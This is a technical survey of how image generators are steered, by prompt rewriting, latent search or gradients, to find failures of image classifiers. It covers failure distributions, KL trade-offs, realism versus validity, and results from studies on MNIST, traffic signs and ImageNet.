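# Steering image generators toward classifier failures: black-box search, gradients and realism

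## How a generator can be steered toward a classifier's mistakes

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network today, that assigns an image a label such as "fly" or "crayfish", usually with a probability for every label on its list. Developers measure its accuracy on a test set, a fixed collection of photographs with known labels. This gives a good estimate of the average error rate but reveals little about rare errors. If a classifier fails mainly on flies that sit on flowers, and the test set holds two such photographs, they are too few to reveal the pattern. An image generator can supply as many more as a tester has the time and computing power to produce, but a good classifier will label most of those correctly too. Steering is any procedure that produces failures more often than plain sampling does, whether by rewriting a text prompt or by computing gradients.

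### Latents, conditioning and diffusion

A generator turns a vector of random numbers, called the latent, into an image. Small changes to the latent usually make small changes to the image, which is why searching among latents can work. Most generators also take conditioning, an extra input that specifies what the image should show. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) used a generative adversarial network, which maps a latent to an image in a single pass, and conditioned it on a class label. In text-to-image systems, the conditioning is a text prompt that another network has encoded as vectors.

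A diffusion model runs its network many times to generate one image. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) describes the process for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model with public weights. The first latent is pure Gaussian noise. At each step, a denoising network receives the current latent, the step number and the encoded prompt, and predicts the noise in the latent. The sampler removes the predicted noise to estimate the clean latent, then adds back a smaller amount of noise. After the last step, a separate decoder turns the clean latent into pixels. The network usually runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the sampler amplifies the difference between the two predictions to strengthen the prompt's effect.

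Early samplers added fresh random noise at every step. A later one, DDIM, reuses the predicted noise instead, so the only randomness is in the first latent, and the same latent and prompt always produce the same image. The image is therefore a deterministic function of these inputs, and anyone who has the network's weights can compute its derivative.

### Two meanings of "black box"

In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) looked for failures of classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. In a footnote on the central choice of method, they note that one could steer the generation by optimising latents or conditioning through gradient ascent on the cross-entropy loss, but they assumed "only black-box access" to the generator and sampled from it instead.

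The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99 percent and 4.6 when it is 1 percent, so raising the loss pushes the classifier toward a mistake. The gradient lists how much the loss would rise per unit of change in each number of the latent. Gradient ascent moves the latent a small step in the gradient's direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020), a generator alters a given photograph, for example by changing its lighting, and the search for the highest loss stays within a ball of fixed radius in the latent space.

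"Black box" causes some confusion in this literature because it can refer to either the generator or the classifier. Wiles and colleagues apply it to the generator in the footnote and to the classifier elsewhere in the same paper. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies it only to the classifier. Its method uses only the classifier's output probabilities, but it changes the diffusion model's latents between denoising steps. It is better to ask separately whether the generator is open and whether the classifier is.

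When the generator and classifier are both open, the whole chain from latent to loss is differentiable, and Augustin and colleagues propagate the gradient from the classifier back through every denoising step. A closed generator with an open classifier is a more unusual combination. An example is the interpretability agent in *AnyBottle* (2026), a language model that writes prompts for a text-to-image tool and reads how strongly one internal unit of a vision model responds to the resulting images. The agent is designed to label that unit, not to find failures, but a version that searched for failures would need the same access.

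| | Classifier open | Classifier closed |
|---|---|---|
| Generator open | Augustin and colleagues: follow the loss gradient back into latents and conditioning | Chen and colleagues: change latents, using only the classifier's probabilities |
| Generator closed | *AnyBottle*: write prompts, read the vision model's internal activations | Wiles and colleagues: write prompts, keep the images that the classifier gets wrong |

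"Closed" describes the access a method uses, which may be less than what is available. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025), an agent writes prompts for the generator Flux.1-dev without using its weights, although anyone can download them. Some closed classifiers return a full list of probabilities, while others return only a label. A label gives a search much less information because it doesn't change as the classifier gets closer to switching its answer.

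A closed generator prevents a tester from computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the latent. By the chain rule, that gradient combines how the loss changes with each pixel and how each pixel changes with the latent. An open classifier is enough to compute the first part, but the second requires access to the generator's internals. With an open classifier and a closed generator, a tester can still use the pixel gradient to alter a finished image, but the result tends to be a hidden perturbation, a change too small for people to notice that flips the classifier's answer. Augustin and colleagues give this as their reason for optimising through a generator.

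A closed classifier doesn't expose its gradient, but one can estimate how its output probabilities vary with the generator's latent by making small random changes to the latent and comparing the probabilities returned. The same method would work with a closed generator if it accepted a numerical latent and gave repeatable output. If a service accepts only text and picks its own random seed, one can change only the wording of the prompt.

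### The failure distribution

Suppose a tester leaves the generator alone, asks it for class y over and over, and keeps each image x that the classifier f gets wrong. Write p(x | y) for the generator's distribution over images of class y. The kept images follow

p(x | y, f(x) ≠ y) = p(x | y) / P(failure) where f(x) ≠ y, and 0 elsewhere.

The failure distribution is the generator's distribution restricted to images the classifier gets wrong. Generating images and keeping only the misclassified ones samples from it exactly. This method has no approximation to tune and needs no access to either model's internals. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) defines the same kind of distribution for aircraft autopilots and driving software, with disturbances such as sensor noise in place of images.

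Finding failures by random sampling can be slow. If each image has probability P of causing a failure, it takes 1/P images on average to find one, and there is still about a 37 percent chance of finding none in the first 1/P images. Wiles and colleagues generated 9.1 million images of Persian cats to collect 20 that one classifier labelled as snow leopards. Diffusion models make the search slower because each image takes many network passes. *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (2024) identifies generation time as the main obstacle to large-scale testing.

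What the tester gets for that price is a guarantee about distortion. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p), the average of ln(q/p) over draws from q. It is zero when q and p agree and grows as q concentrates on things that p makes rare. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, work out the relevant result for text, and nothing in the proof depends on text. Take any distribution q that produces only failures. On the failures, p equals the failure distribution multiplied by P(failure), so

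KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ failure distribution) − ln P(failure).

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when q is the failure distribution. So among all distributions that produce only failures, the failure distribution is the closest to p, at a distance of −ln P(failure). Gradients can greatly reduce the computation needed to find failures, but no method that produces only failures can stay closer to the generator's normal output than sampling from the generator and keeping only the failures.

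Kim and colleagues also point out that conditioning preserves the relative frequencies of failures. If failures with a green background are ten times as common as failures in snow under p, they stay ten times as common among the kept images. A tester can therefore count the kept images to learn which failures are most common, at least under the generator's distribution. Optimisation does not guarantee this. Delecki and colleagues observe that search methods based on it tend to converge on a single failure, typically the most extreme or the most likely one.

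Changing the prompt can expose failures with fewer images, without access to the generator's internals. A failure often requires both a rare scene and a rare error within that scene. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected number of draws grows as one over the product of the two probabilities. If one crayfish image in a thousand contains a net, and a classifier fails on one in fifty of those, plain sampling needs about 50,000 images per failure of this sort. A prompt that asks for a net needs about fifty, but it is hard to guess that "net" is the word to add.

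### One dimension, worked through

In a toy example of the trade-off, the latent is a single number z with a standard normal distribution, and the classifier fails whenever z is greater than 3.

Plain sampling produces a failure with probability 0.00135, or about once in 741 draws. The kept values have a mean of 3.28, close to the threshold of 3, because a normal distribution falls so quickly that most values above 3 are only just above it. The KL divergence of their distribution from p is −ln 0.00135, or about 6.6.

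If gradient ascent uses z itself as the score, as a stand-in for the classifier's loss, the slope is 1 everywhere, so the search continues past z = 3 until the steps run out. If that happens at z = 6, the search has found a failure in at most a few dozen evaluations. But the probability density there is about 730,000 times lower than at z = 3 (the ratio is the exponential of 13.5), and plain sampling would produce a value that high about once in a billion draws. The search shows that a failure exists in this direction, but it reveals almost nothing about the failures a user of the classifier would meet.

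Practical gradient methods restrict the latent in some way. Wong and Kolter set a hard limit on its size. In the toy case, a limit of 3.3 would work well but a limit of 2.9 would find nothing, and the tester does not know the threshold in advance. Song and colleagues use a soft penalty that keeps the latent near a random starting point, partly so that different starts lead to different failures.

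A more principled method is to reweight the density p by multiplying it by exp(βS), where S is a score that is larger for images closer to failure and β sets the strength, then rescaling so that the total is 1. Khandait and colleagues prove that the resulting "tilted" distribution is the closest to p in KL divergence among all distributions with at least the same average score. They also show that tilting raises the failure rate if failures tend to have higher scores than non-failures. With the cross-entropy loss as the score and β = 1, tilting divides the density of each image by the classifier's probability for the correct label, so an image with a probability of 1 percent gains a factor of 99 relative to an image with 99 percent.

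In one dimension, multiplying a standard normal density by exp(3z) gives a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1. Half of its draws fail, so the expected wait for a failure drops from 741 draws to 2, and the typical failure is moderate. The logarithm of the tilted density has slope 3 − z, where 3 comes from the score and −z pulls back toward ordinary latents. Unchecked gradient ascent on the score omits the −z term. Most gradient methods for diffusion models can be read as attempts to keep both terms, with varying success.

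The tilted draws that fail have a mean of 3.80, which is somewhat too extreme to match the failure distribution. Keeping each failure with probability exp(−3(z − 3)) discards more of the extreme ones and recovers the exact failure distribution, at about 8 draws per failure kept.

| Procedure | Draws per failure | Mean of the output | KL divergence from p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from p, keep failures | 741 | 3.28 | 6.6 |
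| Sample from tilted p, keep everything | 2 | 3.00 | 4.5 |
| Sample from tilted p, keep failures | 2 | 3.80 | 7.6 |
| Sample from tilted p, keep failures, thin out the extreme ones | 8 | 3.28 | 6.6 |

The second row is below the floor of 6.6 only because half of its outputs are not failures. The method in the last row has almost no drawback in one dimension, but it requires knowing the ratio between the tilted density and the original at every point, and being able to draw from the tilted density exactly. Steered diffusion models generally allow neither, so their users mostly use the methods in the second and third rows, with an approximate tilt.

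A one-dimensional example also leaves out the problem of several separate failure regions. Delecki and colleagues use a two-dimensional version in which both coordinates are standard normal, and a failure occurs when the second is at least 3 and the first is either at least 3 or at most −3. The failures lie in two distant corners, and plain sampling lands in one of them about once in 274,000 draws. Ascent from a single starting point ends in one corner and doesn't reveal the other.

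### Realism and validity

The toy example models the trade-off between search effort and distortion, and its numbers do not carry over to any real system. It also assumes that p is the distribution one cares about. A real generator only approximates the world, so "close to p" means close to what the generator normally produces. Wiles and colleagues checked 100 generated crayfish and found a blue one in 9 percent of the images, whereas an estimated one in 10,000 living crayfish is blue. Even faithful sampling from such a generator overstates the importance of any failure that involves the colour blue.

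An image's realism is how probable it is under the distribution of real images of interest, and its validity is whether people agree that it shows the class on its label. An image of a blue crayfish is valid but rather unrealistic. Wiles and colleagues also show a realistic but invalid image, which they got by prompting for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon. It contains a convincing lemon but no saltshaker. A classifier that labels this image "lemon" is correct, but a program that compares the label with the prompt records a failure.

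Errors of this kind can outnumber the real failures even when the generator rarely makes them. The generator used by Wiles and colleagues produced the wrong object in 1.45 percent of images, even for unambiguous prompts. If the toy classifier, which fails once in 741 images, were tested on a million images with that error rate and labeled every wrong object correctly, there would be 14,500 generator errors and about 1,330 classifier errors. Generator errors would then make up 92 percent of the apparent failures. Smaller errors matter too. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023), some prompts asked for people in the background but the images often had none, so a failure rate measured on those images applies to a different scene from the one in the prompt.

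Checking validity requires human judges or a substitute for them. Song and colleagues define a failure as an image on which the classifier disagrees with an oracle. Their oracle was a majority vote of five crowd workers, who could also answer that the image showed no class. On ordinary handwritten digits, the vote matched the true label 99.6 percent of the time. That is reassuring for digits, but telling a lynx from a snow leopard is harder for crowd workers.

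Researchers commonly measure realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images. A fixed network called Inception turns each image into a vector of features. FID is the distance between Gaussians fitted to the two sets of vectors, computed from their means and covariances. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. Wiles and colleagues measured an FID of 2.3 between ImageNet's training and test photographs, and 48.3 between the test photographs and the failures they had collected for one classifier. Because FID ignores labels and describes only whole sets, it would barely change if one in every hundred images labelled "saltshaker" actually showed a lemon.

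## Searching the latent space of small generators

Before text-to-image models were good enough, researchers searching for a classifier's failures usually trained their own generator on the same kind of images as the classifier. Much of this work uses MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. A generator for such images makes each one in a single pass, so a search can try many thousands. Later work followed two early methods, one that needs only the classifier's labels and one that needs its gradient.

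### Random search around an input

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, started from an existing image x and looked for the nearest image that gets a different label. They measured nearness in latent space, so they needed a way to get from an image to a latent. They trained a generative adversarial network G on unlabelled images, and then a second network, the inverter I, which maps images to latents. The inverter's loss adds two differences: between x and its reconstruction G(I(x)), and between a random latent z and I(G(z)), the latent that the inverter recovers from z's image. The search then looks for

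z* = the z closest to I(x) for which f(G(z)) ≠ f(x),

and G(z*) is the result.

The simpler of the two procedures draws 5,000 random latents at a distance of at most 0.01 from I(x), generates an image from each and runs the classifier on them. If no label changes, it moves out to the next shell, between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. At the first shell with a change, it returns the closest latent that produced one. The other procedure begins with a wide range. If some samples change the label, the distance of the closest one becomes the new upper limit. If none do, the lower limit moves up to the middle of the range. Once the range is narrow, the procedure samples thin shells just inside the upper limit to look for a closer latent. The second procedure was about four times faster, with similar results. Neither procedure uses gradients, so both work on a random forest, which classifies by a vote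 among decision trees and has no gradient.

The searches give only an upper bound on the shortest distance. The MNIST latent has 64 numbers, and in 64 dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given direction. If the boundary between two labels were flat, the simple procedure would typically first cross it at about twice the shortest distance.

The changes are often easy to interpret. Dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet, an early convolutional network, classify it as a 3. On photographs of churches and towers, the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and in one case turned a tree into a tower. The objective requires only that the classifier's label change, which is a weakness because "tower" may be the correct label for an image that now contains one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small latent changes preserve the class, and that larger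 ones sometimes do not.

More accurate classifiers required larger changes. Over 100 MNIST images, the average latent distance was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45 percent accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet with 98.71 percent. Distance also rose with accuracy across 80 neural networks, and Zhao and colleagues proposed it as a way to compare classifiers without labelled data. The larger changes also looked less natural. In a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses per question, people judged that the images found for the random forest looked handwritten 88 percent of the time, against 71 percent for LeNet's. They preferred the latent-space changes to those of a standard one-step pixel attack in 78 percent of comparisons. But people were asked only about naturalness and similarity to the original. They did not have to name the digit, so the study measured realism but not validity.

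The same search works on text, using an autoencoder that turns sentences into vectors and back. One task was to decide whether a statement follows from a description, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the description was of a man grilling, and the search changed the statement "The man is walking his dog" to "The man is walking by the dog". The weakest of three classifiers then switched from contradiction to entailment. For a mid-range classifier, raters found 86 percent of the altered sentences grammatical and 81 percent similar to the original. For the strongest classifier, the figures were 78 and 58 percent. Zhao and colleagues also ran the search against the October 2017 version of Google Translate and found English sentences with two verbs whose German translations kept only one.

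Researchers still use this kind of gradient-free search, on both small generators and diffusion models. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) replaces the random shells with a population of latents that evolves toward misclassification.

### Gradient descent on the latent

Song and colleagues assumed full access to the classifier. They choose a source class, which the image should show, and a target class, which the classifier should wrongly report. Starting from a random latent z⁰, they lower a loss with three terms, L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂:

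- L₀ = −log f(target | image). It is low when the classifier is confident in the wrong label.
- L₁ = the average over coordinates of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0). It is zero while every coordinate stays within ε of its starting value, and grows linearly beyond that.
- L₂ = −log c(source | image), where c is an auxiliary classifier trained together with the generator. It is low when c still recognises the source class.

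The last term is meant to protect validity, on the hypothesis that c does not share f's mistakes. However, Song and colleagues set its weight to zero in all their MNIST experiments, so validity there depended on the generator and on staying near z⁰. If the classifier is still correct after 100 to 500 steps, the procedure restarts from a new random latent.

The search keeps only images that fool the classifier. The reported success rate is the share of these images in which a majority of crowd workers recognised the source class, so it measures validity rather than how hard the failures were to find.

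| Classifier under attack | Success rate after human check | Success of small pixel changes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first certified defence | 86.6% | at most 35.0% |
| MNIST, second certified defence | 88.8% | at most 5.8% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 85.2% | 10.4% |
| House numbers, adversarially trained | 84.2% | 59.9% |
| Faces labelled female or male, adversarially trained | 91.1% | 20.5% |

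A certified defence comes with a proof that, for most images, no pixel change up to a given size can alter the classifier's answer. Adversarial training trains the classifier on attacked images. The two columns of percentages have different denominators, since the pixel figures are the percentage of attempts that fooled the classifier, so the gap between the columns does not measure relative strength. The proofs still hold because they cover small changes to a given photograph, and Song and colleagues made new images from scratch.

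The results for the digit 1 were much worse than the averages. People confirmed only 48.3 percent of the images against one certified classifier and 57.3 percent against the other, so the generator was at fault about half the time. Song and colleagues argue that the classifier is more likely to be at fault when it disagrees with the generator, but their argument relies on strong assumptions about random and nearly linear networks.

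The generated images were more realistic than those from pixel attacks, but workers could still usually identify them. When asked to pick the artificial image out of a pair, workers succeeded 76.8 and 78.2 percent of the time for the two certified classifiers, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For pixel attacks strong enough to fool the classifiers about as often, they succeeded 92.9 and 87.6 percent of the time.

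Most of the images that fooled the network whose gradient the search followed did not fool other classifiers. On valid images found against the adversarially trained MNIST network, an ordinary network of another design was still right 92.7 percent of the time, and the two certified classifiers were right 77.1 and 84.3 percent of the time. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that adversarial training quickly defends against this search, because the generator stays fixed and the classifier learns to correctly classify any image the generator can make. The result does not show whether the classifier is also right on images that the generator cannot make.

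### A ball in an autoencoder's latent space

Song and colleagues had to pick ε by hand, and used values from 0.001 to 0.1. Wong and Kolter instead learned from data how far a search should go. Their data are pairs of images, an original and a changed version of it, for example one with fog or blur. They trained a conditional variational autoencoder on these pairs. An encoder receives both images and outputs a mean and a spread for each latent coordinate. A decoder g receives the original and a latent drawn from that distribution, and must reproduce the changed version. A third network, the prior, predicts a mean μ and spread σ from the original alone, and the training loss pulls the encoder's distribution toward the prior's. The permitted changes to an image x are then

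S(x) = { g(z, x) : z = μ(x) + σ(x)·u, ‖u‖ ≤ r }.

The procedure updates u by gradient ascent on the classifier's loss, and whenever u leaves the ball of radius r, scales it back to the surface.

Wong and Kolter prove that, for a well-trained autoencoder of this type, the ball contains a latent whose image is close to the real changed version, so the search region does not leave real changes out. They also prove that a random draw from the ball is close on average, though with a much looser bound. Neither theorem implies that every image in the ball looks like a real change. Their counterexample is an error that is zero everywhere except for a spike of height a and width 2/a². As a grows, the average error shrinks toward zero while the maximum grows without limit. Training controls the average error, but a search for the classifier's worst case can still find a latent where the error is large.

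They measured the gap on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 12 kinds of corruption. The reconstruction error was about 0.006 at the best point in the ball, 0.029 on average and 0.17 at the worst point they could find. Some of that gap is harmless, because a good foggy image counts as an error when the target was blurred.

The ball's radius is the length of the longest encoding among held-out pairs, which was 28 for CIFAR-10. Wong and Kolter prefer a ball that is too large to one that is too small. But half of the encodings are shorter than 3.9, so the outer part of the ball contains few real examples. Distance from the centre also varies with the type of corruption, so a ball of radius 5 includes motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out fog, frost and snow.

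A standard classifier was right on 95.2 percent of clean images and 67.0 percent of corrupted ones. When gradient search chose the corruption from a ball of radius 2.7, which holds only the nearest quarter of the encodings, the classifier's accuracy fell to 20.1 percent. Adversarial training in the latent space raised that figure to 72.1 percent and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one point. The theorems give little support for a ball this small, because they require a radius that encloses much of the prior, which is more than 20 for the 500-dimensional latent space. The case for the smaller radii rests on the measured encodings.

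### Latents far from the training distribution

A generative adversarial network trains only on latents drawn from its prior, usually a standard normal distribution. The training loss does not constrain its output for other latents, so it extrapolates, usually badly, when a latent is far from those it trained on. In many dimensions, nearly all draws from the prior lie in a shell around the origin. With 64 coordinates, their length is almost always between 6 and 10, and a latent of length 12 practically never occurs in training. As in the one-dimensional example, the classifier's gradient does not keep the search within the range seen in training, and a malformed image is often the easiest way to raise the classifier's loss.

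Latents between two good ones can also decode to poor images. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) follows straight lines through the latent space of StyleGAN2, a widely used adversarial network, and finds warped shapes and ambiguous classes midway. A search that stops when the label changes may therefore stop at an image that blends two classes.

Pulling latents toward the average latent helps. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) tested the usual method, truncation, in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*. Truncation replaces a latent w with w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), where w̄ is the average latent and ψ is at most 1. Their search mixes an image's latent with one from a rival class and looks for the least mixing that changes the label. They collected 25 of the resulting images per setting and had people check them.

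Truncation with ψ = 0.6 raised the number of valid MNIST images from 11 to 20 out of 25. On CIFAR-10 the number rose from 13 to 17, which could be chance with samples this small. On pictures of clothing, 23 were already valid without truncation, so there was little to gain. As expected, the valid MNIST images became less varied, and the average perceptual distance between them fell from 0.194 to 0.152. But searching closer to the centre of the latent space doubled the yield of valid failures per starting latent on MNIST, from 2.18 to 4.39 percent.

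### Naming the directions

A valid failure is of limited use until someone can identify what in the image caused it. The coordinates of an ordinary latent rarely help, because a standard normal distribution is unchanged by rotation. If we rotated all the latents and built the opposite rotation into the generator's first layer, the images and the training loss would not change. Training therefore does not favor putting stroke thickness on one coordinate over spreading it across forty. The generator is also nonlinear, so the same coordinate can have different effects on different images.

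StyleGAN2 is less affected because it transforms the random latent before passing it to the layers that draw the image. A small network converts it into an intermediate latent, and further layers convert that into "styles", numbers that each scale one feature map in one layer. The space of all these numbers, called StyleSpace, has 9,088 dimensions in the original model for large images. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) cites a disentanglement score of 0.75 for StyleSpace and 0.54 for the intermediate latent. A higher score means that single coordinates correspond more closely to single visual attributes.

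In *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022) used StyleSpace to look for directions along which a classifier gets worse. They added blur and noise to half of the MNIST images and trained both StyleGAN2 and a small classifier on the result. For many generated digits, they computed the gradient of the true class's score with respect to every StyleSpace dimension. They ranked the dimensions by average gradient and used its sign to decide which way to move along each one. Starting from the average digit of a class, they shifted one top-ranked dimension at a time until the classifier's probability for the true class fell to 0.5.

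Le Coz and colleagues named the dimensions afterwards, by eye. Of the ten most influential dimensions for the digit they show, three added noise, three deformed the shape, three hid part of the digit and one made it fainter. Standard corruption benchmarks, which apply fixed filters, do not include the shape changes. The shape changes also produce the images whose validity is most doubtful. The researchers note that a 3 pushed along its influential dimensions tends to turn into an 8, a 1 or a 5, and a classifier that changes its answer at that point is not making an error.

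They also plotted accuracy against distance from the centre of the correctly classified images. Accuracy fell faster for a classifier trained only on clean digits than for one trained on corrupted digits, and faster for 3 and 9 than for 0 and 7. It did not decline steadily when distance was measured over all dimensions, so they recommend using about the 100 most influential ones. They also removed the most distant samples because the generator rendered them poorly.

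Detect, a system built by Chen, Weissl and Stocco, automates the naming. It ranks StyleSpace dimensions by gradient, or by small trial changes if there is no gradient, and shifts the top ones by a fixed amount. A vision-language model then describes what changed and classifies it as relevant or irrelevant to the task. A glasses classifier is expected to respond strongly to glasses, but a strong response to eyebrows or skin colour counts as a spurious dependence. Even StyleSpace does not fully separate attributes. If a shift adds glasses and slightly alters the eyebrows, Detect attributes the effect to the glasses.

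### Recovering a planted fault

Nobody has a complete list of a real classifier's faults against which to check a search. Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, therefore planted a fault for the search to find. Their generator is an autoencoder conditioned on the class label, with a latent of 16 numbers, trained on 39,000 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The search draws each latent coordinate uniformly between −1 and 1, then takes 20 gradient steps to raise the classifier's loss, moving no coordinate by more than 0.5. It takes about five milliseconds per image.

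| Classifier | Failure rate, random latents | Failure rate, gradient search |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.21% | 14.7% |
| MNIST, SpinalNet | 0.32% | 23.9% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional network | 7.8% | 75.9% |
| Traffic signs, spatial transformer | 1.7% | 44.2% |

The search raised the failure rate about 70-fold and 75-fold for the two MNIST classifiers, and about 10-fold and 25-fold for the two traffic sign classifiers. Stop and no-entry signs, with their distinctive shapes and colours, were among the hardest to turn into failures.

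These rates probably include generator errors. The study counts any image whose label differs from the class given to the decoder as a failure, and it has no human check like the one in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), where two people judged each image. When Speth and colleagues widened the starting range from ±1 to ±2 in their parameter study, with no search, the failure rate on traffic signs rose from 7.9 to 32.8 percent. Latents in the wider range have a typical length of about 4.6, only slightly more than the 4 that is normal for a 16-dimensional prior. Speth and colleagues say that latents far from the origin can decode into unrealistic images, and with this autoencoder that seems to start only slightly beyond the normal length.

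To plant the fault, they mislabeled training images with a bright border, more often the brighter the border, and trained new classifiers on the result. They report detailed results for one class, the "no passing" sign. For a classifier trained with 30 percent of the images affected, about 1,000 of 2,000 randomly generated signs had the bright border, and gradient search raised this to about 1,200. A tester who didn't know about the fault could easily overlook this modest shift.

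Clustering gave clearer results. Speth and colleagues took the images for which the classifier gave the true class a low probability, and grouped their latents with a density-based clustering algorithm. To check the groups, they averaged the latents of random images with the bright border and measured each group centre's distance from this average as the largest difference in any one coordinate. For the classifier without the fault, all three groups were more than 1.09 away. For one trained with 10 percent of the images affected, a group of 385 images was 0.41 away and its centre decoded into a sign with bright surroundings, so the search had recovered the fault. A similar test with thick strokes on MNIST also worked.

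The conditions were favourable, though. Speth and colleagues chose brightness and stroke thickness because the autoencoders already encoded them, and the distance measure requires knowing the fault in advance. A tester who didn't know the fault would have to look at the decoded centres and guess what the images in each group have in common. The method also cannot find a fault that involves something absent from the autoencoder's training data. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small colour photographs, the autoencoder produced only blurred images, and Speth and colleagues could not test a classifier.

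## Sampling an untouched text-to-image model

The small generators could draw only the kinds of images they had trained on, and their latents had no names. By 2022, text-to-image models could draw most everyday objects in most settings from a written description. Wiles and colleagues, who first posted their study that August, used text prompts to sample images in bulk from Imagen, a Google diffusion model. They then used Flamingo, a DeepMind model that writes text about images, to describe the ones that the classifier got wrong.

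### From a class name to a tested caption

The search starts with a baseline prompt, which a script builds from the class name and a broader category in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree. For flies, the prompt is "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". Imagen generates many images from this prompt, and the classifier labels each one. An image counts as a failure only if none of the classifier's top three labels is correct or shares a WordNet parent with the correct label. A crayfish labelled as a lobster is therefore not a failure. The share of images that fail is the baseline failure rate.

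The next step groups the failures by the wrong label they received, then by similarity in the feature space of a pretrained network. One caption can then cover a whole group, which saves computation. Poor grouping can produce a caption unrelated to the cause of the failures, but such a caption will not pass the later test, so the search misses a failure rather than reporting a false one.

Flamingo captions the failures. Wiles and colleagues give it three example photographs, which they captioned with several short sentences about the subject, its position and the background. They also force every new caption to begin with the baseline prompt, so that it always names the correct class. In the fly example, the caption added that the fly was in focus on a yellow flower, against a blurred green background. For a group of images, the procedure builds the caption one sentence at a time, choosing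 the sentence that makes the caption fit the whole group best.

At this point the caption is only a hypothesis. To test it, the procedure generates new images from the caption z and measures how often the classifier f fails on them. The caption describes a discovered failure if

P(f(x) ≠ y | z, y) > P(f(x) ≠ y | y).

The images x of class y come from the caption on the left side of the inequality and from the baseline prompt on the right. A targeted version counts only one wrong label, such as "bee" for a fly. Testing on new images matters because a caption can fit the old failures by coincidence. If the failure rate is higher on new images too, the failure is systematic, meaning it affects a group of images that share a property someone can describe.

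The last step shortens the caption. The procedure adds each of the caption's sentences to the baseline prompt separately, keeps the most promising one and then tries dropping its adjectives. For example, "it is on a yellow flower" becomes "it is on a flower". Because the result is ordinary text, a tester can edit it by hand and measure the failure rate again.

### Flies, crayfish and cats

Wiles and colleagues tried this on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. They picked three classes at random and chose one wrong label for each by hand. For every prompt, they generated images until the classifier had given the chosen wrong label 20 times.

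| Class and wrong label | Prompt | Any failure | Chosen wrong label | Images needed for 20 hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly, labelled "bee" | Baseline | 0.48% | 0.0014% | 1.4 million |
| | "it is on a flower" | 4.11% | 0.72% | 2,800 |
| Crayfish, labelled "chainlink fence" | Baseline | 0.93% | 0.00047% | 4.3 million |
| | "it is in a net" | 6.31% | 1.73% | 1,200 |
| Persian cat, labelled "snow leopard" | Baseline | 0.11% | 0.00022% | 9.1 million |
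| | "the background is green" | 0.64% | 0.0032% | 625,000 |

The network labelled a fly as a bee about once in 70,000 baseline images, and about once in 140 when the prompt included a flower. The flower made the bee error about 500 times as common but raised the overall failure rate only ninefold, because most failures with the flower prompt involved other wrong labels. Each rate is based on 20 hits, so each ratio is uncertain by a factor of almost two in either direction, which is small compared with a 500-fold increase. In a separate test, Wiles and colleagues repeated the fly and crayfish comparisons ten times each and found p-values of 0.00015 and 0.00006.

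This reduces the number of images needed only after the search has succeeded. The three examples took about 15.4 million images, 96 percent of them from the baseline prompts. For flies, a tester who had thought of flowers at the start could have skipped the baseline prompts. Later methods try to generate fewer images. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* plans the prompts in advance, and *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* uses earlier results to choose the next prompt.

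Requiring one rare wrong label also greatly increases the number of images needed. The most common wrong label for Persian cats was "lynx", which made up 87.3 percent of their failures. Finding twenty lynx failures would have taken about 21,000 images, instead of the 9.1 million needed for the chosen label. Wiles and colleagues say a single failure typically takes hundreds to thousands of calls to the generator, which fits the rates for any failure but not those for the chosen labels.

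The fly and crayfish effects were also unusually strong. Across 36 further pairs of true and wrong labels, the median increase was about 13-fold, ranging from 2-fold for bees labelled as rock crabs to more than 2,000-fold for flying robins labelled as hummingbirds. A more accurate classifier may have the same weakness to a much smaller degree. A vision transformer, ViT-B/8, was also more likely to label a fly as a bee when the fly was on a flower, but did so only once in about 37,000 such images.

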